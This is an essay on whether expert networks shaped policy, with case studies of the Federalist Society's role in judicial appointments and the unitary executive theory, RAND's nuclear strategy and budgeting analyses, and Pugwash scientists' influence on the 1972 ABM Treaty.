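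Membership becomes a weaker signal of commitment to the movement's ideas as the society succeeds. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 of 100 Republican lawyers are firmly committed to those ideas. If joining has drawbacks, 30 of the 40 might join and only 3 of the other 60, so 91 percent of members are committed. Once membership helps a career, 38 of the 40 might join and 40 of the others, and the share falls to 49 percent. The career incentive is real. Lynch cites a study by Bird and McGee, who found that ties to the society made almost no difference to a nominee's chances of confirmation before 2017 and raised them by roughly 20 percent afterwards. Hollis-Brusky said in an interview for *How the Federalist Society Conquered the American Legal System* (Shamshiri, Hamam and Liroff, 2024) that some students who were not sure they were conservative joined to hedge their bets.

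Members also used what they knew about candidates to oppose them. In 2005 President George W. Bush nominated Harriet Miers, his White House counsel, to the Supreme Court. City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business* says her main qualification was loyalty to him. Conservative lawyers protested so strongly that she withdrew, and Bush chose Alito instead.

### Why judges need scholars

Teles explains the movement's growth in terms of supply and demand. According to *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, a review by the law professor Ilya Somin, Teles's main finding is that public demand for legal change does not produce the people who can bring it about. Someone has to train advocates, set up law firms that will take the cases, and find judges willing to rule for them.

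Ideas matter in this account because judges, unlike senators, have to give reasons for their votes. They must write opinions that other lawyers will find respectable, which is hardest when the court is abandoning its own precedents. Scholars can supply the history and the arguments, but they also need judges, because a legal theory has no force until a court adopts it. Hollis-Brusky quotes the law professor Jack Balkin, who observed that an argument moves faster from "positively loony" to "positively thinkable" when powerful people are willing to make it.

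Hollis-Brusky starts from the concept of an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and aims and whose knowledge policymakers rely on. She thinks the concept fits lawyers imperfectly, because nothing like a scientific experiment can refute a reading of the Constitution. The authority of a reading therefore depends heavily on who holds office, so she calls the society a "political epistemic network", in which getting members into power is part of making their ideas respectable.

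Hollis-Brusky (2013), in *It's the Network*, traced the society's ideas through court opinions in 12 cases on federalism and the separation of powers. She listed 1,190 people who had spoken at the society's national conferences, removed the liberal guests, and searched the opinions for the network's scholarship and favourite historical sources. The network's ideas appeared most in the opinions that moved farthest from established law, as one would expect if judges need outside help to justify a break with precedent.

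This evidence does not show that the help changed anyone's vote, and Hollis-Brusky doesn't define influence that way. A justice who has already decided to overrule a precedent will also look for citations. For her 2015 book, she also chose areas of law that had turned conservative, so it leaves out arguments the society's members made for decades without success.

The importance of the society's ideas also varied by subject. Hollis-Brusky told Shamshiri and colleagues that a popular movement already believed in an individual right to own guns, and that the society's scholars followed it, finding historical support that judges could cite. On campaign finance, the society's lawyers took the lead in challenging a consensus in both parties that government could limit political spending.

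### From a Reagan memo to *Trump v. Slaughter*

The theory of the unitary executive has one of the best-documented histories of any idea the society promoted. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the president. Supporters conclude that the president must control everyone who exercises that power, and must therefore be able to dismiss them. But in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could protect members of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that Khan later led, from dismissal without good cause.

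*Helping Ideas Have Consequences* (Hollis-Brusky, 2011) found that the theory took shape in Ronald Reagan's Justice Department. In February 1981 government lawyers used an early version to defend White House control over new regulations, and by 1988 they had relied on some form of it in seven formal opinions. The attorney general, Edwin Meese, held seminars on it that persuaded Charles Fried, who argued the government's cases before the Supreme Court. Calabresi, who worked for Meese, compared the department to a conservative think tank.

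The Supreme Court was not persuaded, and in *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) it upheld a law that protected independent prosecutors from dismissal. Antonin Scalia, who had been the first faculty adviser of the society's Chicago chapter, was the only dissenter. His dissent used many of the same historical sources as the Justice Department's brief.

His dissent gave scholars an argument to develop. Hollis-Brusky counted 38 law review articles that named the unitary executive between 1973 and 1988, and 76 in the four years after *Morrison*. During Bill Clinton's presidency the theory's supporters were out of government, but the society and its academic members kept working on it. Under George W. Bush the phrase "unitary executive" appeared in 90 executive branch documents, compared with 27 in the previous twenty years.

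Calabresi and Christopher Yoo published a history of the unitary executive theory in 2008. The Supreme Court limited *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) in 2010 and 2020, and in 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission. Calabresi (2026) used the book to argue that several presidents had opposed *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June, the Supreme Court overruled what remained of that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts quoted the same essay by Alexander Hamilton on unity in the executive that Reagan's lawyers had cited forty years before. *A President Unbound*, a commentary in the *California Law Review*, describes the decision as an embrace of the unitary executive theory.

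The argument survived from the memo to the ruling, and Hollis-Brusky makes a convincing case that the society helped keep it alive. But the Court's members had changed. None of the justices who rejected Scalia's view in 1988 was still serving, and all six in the *Slaughter* majority had ties to the society. Roberts and Alito had been young lawyers in Reagan's Justice Department. Scholarly opinion, meanwhile, may have moved the other way. In *The Unitary Executive*, Sunstein recalls that he and others thought the theory plainly correct in the early 1980s, and writes that it has "taken a battering" in the past twenty years. If persuasion had been the main cause, the Court would probably have adopted the theory when it had more support among scholars.

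Presidents also have their own reason to like a doctrine that gives them more power. Calabresi's examples of presidents who disliked *Humphrey's Executor* include Franklin Roosevelt and Harry Truman, who both served before the Federalist Society existed.

### Do members rule differently?

NOTUS's *Can Trump Usurp the Federalist Society?* cites a ProPublica analysis that found that 86 percent of Trump's first-term choices for the appeals courts and the Supreme Court were members of the society. The share was probably lower among trial judges. An early count from the Constitutional Accountability Center found at least 28 members among Trump's first 58 nominees to the lower courts, although 17 of the 18 appeals court nominees reported some connection to the society.

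Such figures do not by themselves show that the society chose anyone. If almost every well-qualified conservative lawyer belongs to it, a president who ignored membership would still appoint mostly members. Comparing members' rulings with those of other Republican appointees is more informative.

Scherer and Miller found in 2009 that appeals court judges who belonged to the Federalist Society ruled more conservatively than other judges nominated by Republican presidents in disputes over police searches and the powers of the states.

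Lynch studied the Supreme Court, using scores that political scientists calculate from each justice's votes. The scores run from about −4.5 for the most liberal to 4.2 for the most conservative, and Lynch measured how fast each justice moved:

average drift = (score this term − score in first term) ÷ years on the Court.

Alito's score rose from 1.422 to 2.473 in sixteen years, or about 0.07 a year. In Lynch's model, justices with ties to the society move right by an average of 0.05 points a year, while other Republican appointees move left by 0.07. Over fifteen years, this difference of 0.12 a year would add up to 1.8 points, more than the distance between Alito and the median justice in 2021.

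This fits Hollis-Brusky's view that the society acts as a rival audience that praises conservative judges for consistency and criticizes them for drifting. Calabresi told her that the society "absolutely" helped to keep justices in check. But Lynch's 241 observations come from only fifteen justices, seven with ties to the society and eight without. The last Republican appointee without such ties was Souter in 1990, so the two groups mostly come from different periods, and later presidents had learned to vet candidates more carefully. Catholic justices also moved right, by nearly as much. The number of society-linked colleagues on the Court made no difference, which counts somewhat against Lynch's explanation that like-minded people push one another towards more extreme views.

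Neither study can separate the effect of selecting people who already agreed from the effect of changing minds. The research on Manne's courses could do this better because judges attended in mid-career, so their earlier rulings could be compared with their later ones. Federalist Society members usually join as students, before they have made any rulings. The clearest conversions in this history took place in Reagan's Justice Department, where Fried changed his mind and Michael Rappaport, later a law professor, learned a theory that his Yale course on administrative law had never mentioned. The evidence for selection is therefore stronger, but selecting people for their beliefs still requires a set of ideas to select for. In Hollis-Brusky's interviews, members named originalism more often than any other principle that united them.

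Elections could explain much of the change without either the society's ideas or its network. The Volokh Conspiracy's review, *Teles's The Rise of The Conservative Legal Movement*, points out that Teles says little about Reagan's judicial appointments, which included well-known academics such as Posner. Posner's reputation came from law and economics, so Reagan did not need the society to find him.

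### The liberal copy

Liberal lawyers founded the American Constitution Society in 2001 on the Federalist Society's model, with student chapters, lawyers' chapters and conferences. It has had much less influence than the Federalist Society, and it is close to a comparison case, which most histories of movements lack.

In *Four Theses on the Conservative Legal Movement* (Programmable Mutter), the political scientist Henry Farrell attributes the difference between the Federalist Society and its liberal rival, the American Constitution Society, to patronage. An ambitious conservative student has to be active in the Federalist Society to have a good chance of a clerkship with a conservative judge. The American Constitution Society has no such influence over clerkships with liberal judges, and Farrell thinks it shows what the Federalist Society would look like if it offered only debate. He also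 suggests a test. If a reform took the choice of clerks away from individual judges, the Federalist Society should lose much of its power to attract lawyers.

According to Hollis-Brusky, conservative students in 1982 had almost no one to help them, and the society filled that gap. Liberals already had many professors, firms and advocacy groups, so another organization added little. They also have no single theory to organize around, and no justice who championed one the way Scalia championed originalism.

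These explanations could all be true, and two organizations are too few to tell which matters most. The liberal society also started nineteen years later and had worse luck with Supreme Court vacancies. Since 2001, Republican presidents have filled five seats and Democratic presidents three, partly because the Senate refused to consider Barack Obama's last nominee in 2016.

### The break with Trump

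In 2016 Trump and the society's leaders each had something the other needed. Many conservatives distrusted him, and The Washington Times (2025) reports that a society-backed list of possible justices helped win them over. He promised judges "all picked by the Federalist Society", and the three justices he appointed in his first term all came from lists Leo had prepared.

The alliance ended in May 2025, after a panel of the US Court of International Trade ruled against Trump's tariffs. One of its three judges was a Trump appointee with ties to the society. Axios' *Trump declares war on his own judicial legacy* quotes the president's complaint that the society had given him "bad advice" and his description of Leo as a "sleazebag". Stephen Miller, a senior White House official, said the administration would not use the society to choose judges at all. (Leo told NOTUS that neither he nor the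 society had played any part in appointing the three judges.)

Trump's judicial nominations changed much less than his language. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's First Judicial Nominees Have Federalist Society Ties* (2025) reported that his first five nominees of the second term were all members of the society, and had been since law school or the start of their careers. A year after the break, The Hill's newsletter The Gavel, as reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff, found that all but one of his confirmed appeals court nominees had appeared at one of the society's events, though this is weaker evidence than membership. AllSides' *Inside Trump's judicial machine as he takes tighter control of nominations* (2026) described a "hybrid model" in which Trump was more personally involved but chose from largely the same pool.

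He had few alternatives. Other groups, such as Mike Davis's Article III Project, offered to vet candidates for boldness and loyalty, but they lacked the society's four decades of student chapters. One lawyer on a society committee told NOTUS that a president who relied on his former defence lawyers and Twitter personalities would soon run out of them. Republican senators, who had to confirm the nominees, still liked the society.

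The exception was Emil Bove, Trump's former criminal defence lawyer. Whelan publicly opposed Bove's nomination, as conservatives had opposed Miers's twenty years earlier, but this time the Senate confirmed the nominee. The cases are not equivalent, because an appeals court seat matters less than one on the Supreme Court, but the network could apparently no longer veto a loyalist the president really wanted. By May 2026 Trump had nominated two more of his personal lawyers, Justin Smith and Matthew Schwartz, to appeals courts. Smith was due to speak at a society summit, which suggests that membership and personal loyalty to Trump can go together.

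Judges no longer need the president once they are appointed. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's most sweeping tariffs by six votes to three. Roberts, Barrett and Neil Gorsuch joined the three liberals, while Alito, Kavanaugh and Clarence Thomas dissented, according to CBS News' *Why the Supreme Court struck down Trump's most sweeping tariffs*. The six justices with ties to the society split evenly, and two of Trump's three appointees voted against him. Roberts and Gorsuch relied on the doctrine that Congress must settle major policy questions, according to Reason (2026). Conservative justices had used the same doctrine in 2023 to block President Biden's cancellation of student debt. Trump called the majority "disloyal to the Constitution", according to SCOTUSblog.

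In *Slaughter*, four months later, all six justices with ties to the Federalist Society sided with Trump. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Court also ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve's board while her case continued. On 30 June the Court held that nearly all children born on American soil are citizens, according to the society's *The Future of Birthright Citizenship* (2026). Only three justices lack ties to the society, so at least two of the six must have joined each of those two majorities. The six are most dependable for a president who wants what the movement already believed. When the movement's principles conflict or give no clear answer, belonging to the same network does not make the justices vote together.

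The society depended less on Trump's goodwill than on Republicans winning elections. *The Conservative Legal Movement's Post-Election Crashout Is Here, and It Is Spectacular* (Willis, 2026), a hostile but detailed commentary, reports that Trump had appointed 57 judges in his second term by early November. Democrats then won the Senate, so they can block his nominees starting in January 2027. Willis expects younger conservatives to wait for the next Republican majority, but thinks that James Ho and Amul Thapar, appeals judges long seen as candidates for the Supreme Court, have probably missed their chance.

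## How much did RAND's analysts shape American nuclear strategy?

Analysts at the RAND Corporation influenced how the Air Force protected its bombers and probably had some effect on how many missiles it bought. They had much less effect on what the military planned to do if a nuclear war came. RAND, a Californian research organization that now also studies artificial intelligence, worked for the American military from the start, whereas members of the Federalist Society had to win government jobs before they could apply its ideas. In the 1950s RAND's economists and mathematicians studied how a nuclear war might begin and how to deter one, and in 1961 several of them moved into the Pentagon.

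### A contractor that chose its own questions

The Army Air Forces set up Project RAND at the end of the Second World War, under a contract with the Douglas Aircraft Company, to keep civilian scientists working on military problems. The head of the newly independent Air Force approved RAND's separation from Douglas in February 1948, and RAND became a non-profit corporation that May, according to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*. A loan from the Ford Foundation and a bank loan guaranteed by the foundation gave it $1 million in operating capital, according to Philanthropy Roundtable.

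The Air Force remained RAND's main client for many years, but it gave the researchers unusual latitude. According to a RAND anniversary volume (1996), the founders believed RAND would do its best work with ready access to the Air Force at all levels and as much freedom as possible to set its own goals. RAND's staff also held security clearances, so they could use secret figures on American bombers and intelligence estimates of Soviet ones. Most university scholars could not see this material, so few outsiders could check RAND's results.

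RAND offered senior officers short courses on its methods too, much as Henry Manne later did for federal judges.

### Where to keep the bombers

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how to choose overseas bases for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the nuclear bombers. Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, offered the problem to Albert Wohlstetter, a logician who had been managing research and development at a company that made prefabricated houses. Wohlstetter at first thought it was a routine logistics problem.

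The plan for 1956 relied on about 1,600 B-47s, medium-range jets that could attack targets up to 1,750 nautical miles from their base without refuelling. Their 30 American bases were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from Soviet industry, so in a war most of the bombers would move to about 70 bases abroad. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, considered the possibility that a force overseas, being closer to its targets, could fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as it could from home.

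But Soviet bombers could reach those bases just as easily. The study's final report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266, 1954) by Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, compared four basing arrangements.

| Arrangement in wartime | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Operate from bases near the Soviet Union | Bombers stay within easy reach of attack |
| Operate from overseas bases farther back | Longer flights, and still vulnerable |
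| Fly from the United States and refuel in the air | Needs a huge fleet of tankers |
| Fly from the United States and refuel on the ground overseas | Bombers are exposed for a few hours |

The researchers calculated the cost, under each arrangement, of destroying a fixed set of Soviet industrial targets while Soviet forces attacked the bombers in the air and at their bases. This let them count tankers, base defences and wrecked aircraft on one scale. RAND called the method systems analysis. Acquisition Talk's *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics* (2019) explains that it is more a way of finding out how the answer changes with the assumptions than a search for one best answer.

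Refuelling bombers in the air was very expensive over long distances, because each additional tanker extended their range by less than the one before. Reaching targets 3,600 nautical miles away cost three times as much as reaching those within the B-47's normal radius, and reaching targets 5,200 nautical miles away cost ten times as much. A refuelling base on the ground added only about 15 percent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing.

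Whether operating from forward bases cost less than refuelling in the air depended on how many bombs the Soviet Union used against the bases. If it committed 30 bombs and 200 bombers, forward bases cost less than air refuelling but more than ground refuelling. With 120 bombs and 400 bombers, they lost their advantage over air refuelling. The size of the attack affected ground refuelling much less, because only a small part of the force would be on the refuelling bases at any moment. Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore preferred ground refuelling.

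They also found that a surprise attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75 to 85 percent of the medium bombers on bases in the United States. If the crews had enough warning to fly them away, the loss would be under 20 percent.

The study changed what counted as a cheap weapon, because

cost per surviving bomber = cost per bomber bought ÷ share that survives.

In one comparison, better defences for the overseas bases raised the cost per bomber bought by 30 percent but lowered the cost per surviving bomber by 35 percent, which implies that the share surviving doubled (1.30 ÷ 0.65 = 2). A budget officer who looked only at the purchase price would have rejected the defences.

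Wohlstetter's group introduced the terms "first strike", for the attack that opens a nuclear war, and "second strike", for retaliation with whatever survives it. In a 1956 follow-up study, the group argued that owning nuclear weapons was not enough to deter an attack. If Soviet leaders could destroy most of SAC on the ground, they might decide in a severe crisis that attacking was less risky than waiting. Wohlstetter made the argument public in his 1959 *Foreign Affairs* article "The Delicate Balance of Terror". The idea that both sides are safer when neither can disarm the other became important in later arms-control talks.

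### What the Air Force did with the study

According to RAND's 1956 report, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, asked RAND in 1952 to speed up the work. The team finished a summary in 1953 and briefed it widely at headquarters and Air Force commands. Many officers resisted, but by late 1953 the Air Force had accepted the main conclusion, and R-266 calls the original plan the "formerly programmed" system. RAND's *Our History* says its researchers helped ensure that the bombers would survive a surprise attack.

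R-266 contains some evidence that RAND's influence was more modest. It says that the Air Force was already changing its plans because the Soviet stockpile was growing, and that many of the planned overseas sites would suit the new system. But RAND had been giving its briefings for a year by then, so it may have prompted some of those changes.

The Air Force also took years to act on the conclusion. SAC still had 30 overseas bases in 1957 and kept rotating bombers through some of them until the early 1960s. By then it had other reasons to bring the bombers home, including tighter budgets and jet tankers that made mid-air refuelling much more practical. RAND had been right about the danger to the overseas bases, but the Air Force moved towards a solution that R-266 had rejected as too expensive.

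Missiles soon changed the problem. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned colleagues that the defences RAND was recommending for the 1950s would be useless against intercontinental missiles. One answer was to put American missiles in submarines, which are very hard to find. The Navy developed missile submarines for its own reasons and sent the first on patrol in 1960. Even without RAND, the United States would therefore probably have acquired a force that could survive a first strike, but its bombers might have remained exposed for several more years.

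### Into the Pentagon

Robert McNamara, the president of the Ford Motor Company, became President Kennedy's secretary of defense in 1961 and made Hitch the department's comptroller. Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, became head of systems analysis at 31, according to Acquisition Talk. Henry Rowen, one of the researchers behind R-266, also took a post there. The three already knew one another's work well. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) had thanked Hitch, Enthoven and the strategist William Kaufmann for their criticism and advice.

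People called the newcomers the Whiz Kids, a nickname first given to McNamara and nine other former Army Air Forces officers whom Ford hired in 1946. In the Pentagon, the nickname was unflattering. American Heritage attributes the hostility toward the newcomers to their youth, their occasional tactlessness and their methods, which threatened the usual bargaining among the armed services and with Congress.

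McNamara needed people like RAND's economists because he wanted to control the services' budgets himself. They had security clearances, a decade's knowledge of the weapons, and a budgeting method they had already tried out in 1952, when RAND produced the first programme-based budget for the Air Force. Hitch turned the idea into the planning-programming-budgeting system (PPBS).

Under the old system, each service divided its share of the money largely by categories such as pay, construction and equipment. PPBS grouped spending by purpose. Officials put the Air Force's bombers and the Navy's missile submarines in one programme because both were for nuclear retaliation. They projected the costs several years ahead, compared different ways of achieving that purpose, and wrote the first year of the chosen plan into the annual budget.

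The comparison could favour a weapon that looked expensive. Suppose a warhead on a bomber costs $10 million and has a 30 percent chance of surviving a first strike, while one on a submarine costs $20 million and has an 80 percent chance. Each surviving warhead costs about $33 million on bombers and $25 million on submarines. Enthoven often said this was second-year economics, though he thought it took a doctorate to make anyone believe it.

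### From "no cities" to assured destruction

American policy in the 1950s threatened massive nuclear retaliation for Soviet aggression. Kaufmann had worked at RAND on an alternative called counterforce, which meant aiming at the enemy's military forces and trying to avoid its cities. If the United States spared Soviet cities at first, Soviet leaders would have a reason to spare American ones. In June 1962, McNamara publicly adopted this "no cities" approach in a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan.

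The counterforce policy did not last long. Talk of fighting a nuclear war like an ordinary one frightened people, and counterforce had no obvious limit, because the attacker needs more warheads whenever the other side builds more missiles. Kaufmann recalled in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001) that SAC's leaders responded to the speech by asking for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara kept asking Kaufmann where the ceiling was.

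McNamara's staff used assured destruction to set a ceiling on the size of the nuclear force. The United States would buy enough weapons that those surviving a first strike could still destroy half of Soviet industry and 20 to 25 percent of the population. The staff calculated that warheads equivalent to 400 megatons would suffice, and gave that capacity separately to the bombers, the land-based missiles and the submarines. Targeting cities made a ceiling possible because the Soviet Union had a limited number of large cities, so each additional warhead would destroy less than the one before.

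The percentages were largely arbitrary. Kaufmann called assured destruction a "white lie" meant mainly to fend off the Air Force. SAC's leaders had wanted 10,000 Minutemen, and the Air Force got 1,000. Any president would probably have refused to pay for 10,000, but the doctrine gave McNamara a principled reason to stop well short of that.

### Declared doctrine and the war plans

A nuclear doctrine guides which weapons to buy as well as how to use them, as *Nuclear Strategy and Targeting Doctrine* (1999) points out. Assured destruction guided weapons purchases far more than plans for using the weapons.

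Strategic Air Command had long drawn up its own war plans. Curtis LeMay, who commanded it until 1957, recalled getting little from Washington except perhaps some guidance on targets. The first plan to combine Air Force and Navy nuclear weapons, finished in December 1960, was essentially for one enormous attack on the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. McNamara's team then got the military to add options, including attacks on military targets that avoided cities. These options are the best evidence that RAND's ideas affected the war plans, but even the smaller ones were huge.

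When McNamara went from talking about "no cities" to talking about assured destruction, the planners did not switch their weapons from Soviet forces to Soviet cities. "Our philosophy has always been counterforce," Russell Dougherty, a former SAC commander, told Air & Space Forces Magazine. His claim that SAC never targeted cities is true only in a narrow sense, because the plans included industrial targets in cities, and he accepted that attacks on military targets alone would have killed tens of millions of civilians.

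Smaller options came much later, partly through another RAND analyst. James Schlesinger became secretary of defense in 1973 and introduced more limited and flexible nuclear plans the following year. He could do so partly because missiles had become more accurate and computers could handle more complicated planning. RAND had argued for flexibility more than a decade before the military could carry out much of it.

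### Did the analysts only supply reasons?

In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan gave RAND a central role in American nuclear strategy. A *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* item about the book, reposted as *The indelicate balance of nuclear modernization* on Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire (2016), calls RAND's warnings about vulnerable bombers instrumental in shaping the American arsenal. In *How Much Is Enough?*, Enthoven and Smith (1971) describe how McNamara's office used PPBS to judge military needs. Their account of the method is essential, but they ran the office and had every reason to think it mattered.

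The historian Bruce Kuklick argues in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that many of these thinkers at best justified policies that officials had already adopted for political reasons. According to a review of the book in *Origins*, President Eisenhower disliked abstract theory, and the Air Force of the 1950s generally ignored RAND's suggestions unless they justified a bigger budget. The analysts gained influence only when Kennedy's administration hired them, and Kuklick thinks they understood their problems no better than earlier decision-makers had understood theirs.

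R-266 is a partial exception. It did not recommend a larger air force, since the preferred system needed roughly the planned number of bombers and somewhat fewer tankers, and the Air Force still accepted its main conclusion. But the study helped the Air Force protect its bombers, which it already badly wanted to do.

Assured destruction fits Kuklick's argument much better. McNamara wanted to limit spending on missiles, and his analysts produced a standard that limited it. Yet the standard assumed that a nuclear force should be judged by what would survive a first strike, an idea RAND had spent years teaching. Officials who ask for a justification still depend on the ideas that experts have available.

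### Vietnam and the civilian agencies

Kuklick's harshest criticism concerns the Vietnam War, which he thinks McNamara treated as "an applied social science experiment". Kennedy's advisers believed that carefully increasing the pressure had made the Soviet Union back down in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Kuklick thinks they misread the crisis, because the Soviets had been bluffing, and then used the same approach against North Vietnam in very different circumstances. North Vietnam's leaders were willing to accept enormous losses.

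Enthoven and Smith answer that their office had little to do with the strategy in Vietnam, and that the war suffered from too little analysis. This is a fair defence of the office, but it does not cover RAND's own work in Vietnam. In the mid-1960s Leon Gouré, who led RAND's interviews with prisoners and defectors, told officials that bombing was wearing down the Viet Cong. Colleagues who read the same interviews disagreed. Officials who favoured the bombing welcomed Gouré's version, which fits Kuklick's theory.

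PPBS also failed outside the Pentagon. President Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt it in 1965, and the Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971. Most of these agencies had few trained analysts and lacked the decade of preparation that RAND had done for the Air Force. Their aims were also harder to compare than the costs of two bombers, and Congress kept appropriating money under the old budget categories. In *Systems Analysis and the Political Process*, Schlesinger (1967) had complained that people wasted far too much attention on whether such methods were desirable in theory, when the methods had to work in a highly political setting. The Defense Department kept PPBS after McNamara and most of his analysts had left.

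## Did scientists' meetings such as Pugwash produce arms control treaties?

Meetings between American and Soviet scientists probably helped turn Soviet leaders against missile defence before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, but the two governments might well have signed that treaty without the meetings. The most famous of these meetings are the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. Unlike RAND's analysts, who worked for one government, the Pugwash scientists tried to influence both sides of the Cold War. Their meetings were an early form of Track II dialogue, unofficial talks between experts from rival states, some of whom have access to their governments.

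### A manifesto and a fishing village

Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, trace the origins of Pugwash to alarm over radioactive fallout from a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in the Pacific in March 1954. The bomb exploded with far more force than its designers had expected. Fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone, made the crew ill and killed one of them. Officials insisted that fallout was not much of a danger, and scientists contradicted them in public.

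The philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto in July 1955 that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before he died. It warned that hydrogen bombs put the future of the human race in doubt and urged scientists to meet and discuss what to do. Ten of the eleven people who signed had won a Nobel prize or later won one. In 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Cyrus Eaton, a steel magnate with an estate there, paid for the meeting.

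A small committee chose the topics and sent the invitations. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London, ran the organization until 1973. Delegates came as individuals, not as representatives of their governments, and spent three to five days discussing papers in private. The organizers then published a statement of the main findings. They stopped taking Eaton's money after a few years, because Americans had come to see his anti-war work as pro-Soviet.

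Rotblat said that the participants represented "nobody but ourselves", which was true of some. The British government distrusted Russell and Rotblat, who opposed its nuclear policy. But Kraft and colleagues report that the Chinese and Czechoslovak governments vetted their delegates, gave them instructions and questioned them when they came home. China used the conferences to present itself as peaceful while it was developing its own bomb. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista notes in *Unarmed Forces*, his history of scientists and doctors who worked across the Iron Curtain, that one Soviet participant was a KGB agent who could have reported directly to the leadership.

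This control limited what Soviet delegates could say, but they had better access to their government than American scientists had to theirs. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) notes that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access, while American scientists had to compete with many other groups for a hearing. Convincing a senior member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences was therefore much more useful than convincing a British dissenter, even though the Soviet scientist was less candid.

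### Where the idea of arms control came from

The concept of an epistemic community, which Hollis-Brusky adapted to conservative lawyers, comes from research on international agreements. According to Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, members of such a community share beliefs about causes and aims, as well as standards for judging evidence. He thinks these communities have most influence when governments are uncertain. Officials who don't understand a technical problem may not know what their country's interest is, so they ask experts, and the answer can change what the government wants. Haas accepts that the balance of power between states still limits how far a state will follow this advice.

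Nuclear war suits his theory well, since nobody had experienced a war between two nuclear powers and leaders had to rely on theories about it. *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992) argues that a community of American scientists and strategists developed the idea of arms control. Earlier campaigners had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons or put them under international control. The arms controllers assumed that both superpowers would keep their weapons, and looked for limits that would make either side less likely to use them.

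Many of these people attended a seminar that Harvard and MIT held around 1960. Evangelista's list of participants includes the economist Thomas Schelling, McGeorge Bundy, Jerome Wiesner and Henry Kissinger. Bundy and Wiesner soon advised President Kennedy, and Kissinger later handled secret negotiations with the Soviet Union for President Nixon. The new ideas also reached readers outside government. When the journal *Daedalus* turned its 1960 issue on arms control into a book, the first 20,000 copies sold out.

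In Adler's account, the American government adopted the community's ideas as its basis for negotiation, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. On that account, Pugwash was one of several routes by which American ideas spread, not their source. Kraft and colleagues also doubt that Pugwash was an epistemic community. Its members disagreed about some basic questions. Many Japanese critics, for example, rejected nuclear deterrence altogether, while Pugwash accepted it as a basis for disarmament talks.

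### Why a shield can be dangerous

Anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) are meant to shoot down incoming missiles. The scientists' objection to them depends on the difference between a first strike and retaliation. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and whichever strikes first can destroy 80 percent of the other's. One of them then builds a defence that can stop 150 warheads.

| Attack on the defended country | Warheads launched | Stopped | Arrive |
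|---|---|---|---|
| Its rival strikes first | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |
| Its rival retaliates after a first strike | 200 | 150 | 50 |

The defence is almost useless against a full attack, but it stops three-quarters of the retaliation. The defended country therefore has more reason to strike first in a crisis, and its rival, knowing this, has more reason to attack before it does.

The rival can also build more weapons. If it wants 200 warheads to get through a defence that stops 150, it needs 350 to survive a first strike. With only a fifth surviving, it must own 350 ÷ 0.2 = 1,750, which is 750 more than it would need without the defence. American critics thought the attacker would win this kind of race, since extra warheads and simple decoys were likely to cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them.

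### The argument reaches Moscow

Two American physicists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. The head of the Soviet delegation was apparently very sceptical. He attended more informal meetings with Americans that year, and two of them who had met him before and after thought he had changed his mind.

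In 1964 the Americans argued that a determined attacker could defeat any ABM system, and proposed a treaty to limit such systems. The American physicist Frank von Hippel writes in *Arms Control Physics* that two other important converts or allies, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped persuade the Soviet government. Artsimovich ran the Soviet programme on nuclear fusion, and Millionshchikov was a vice president of the Academy of Sciences.

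Much of the persuasion took place outside the large conferences. The Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, an offshoot of Pugwash, met for ten years from 1965. Soviet scientists could already read American articles against missile defence, but these discussed what was good for the United States. In a small group, they could ask people they had come to know what a treaty would do for the Soviet Union. They needed some convincing, because Soviet military planners still wanted to be able to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. The worry that missile defences would make a first strike more tempting therefore meant little to those planners.

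In 1967 the Soviet government still rejected the argument. It had paraded an ABM in Moscow in November 1964 and was building a system around the city. In June 1967 President Johnson and McNamara met the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and asked him to consider limits on missile defence. Kosygin replied that defences saved lives and that the two countries should limit offensive weapons instead. Three months later McNamara announced that the United States would build a small ABM system.

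That year a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about ABM limits at a Pugwash conference, and political leaders in Moscow learned of the dispute. In December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group. In mid-1968 the Soviet government agreed to talks on both offensive and defensive missiles. Its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969, but by then the Soviet side was interested in strict limits on ABMs.

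The treaty that Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed in May 1972 allowed each country only two ABM sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. In 1974 they reduced this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

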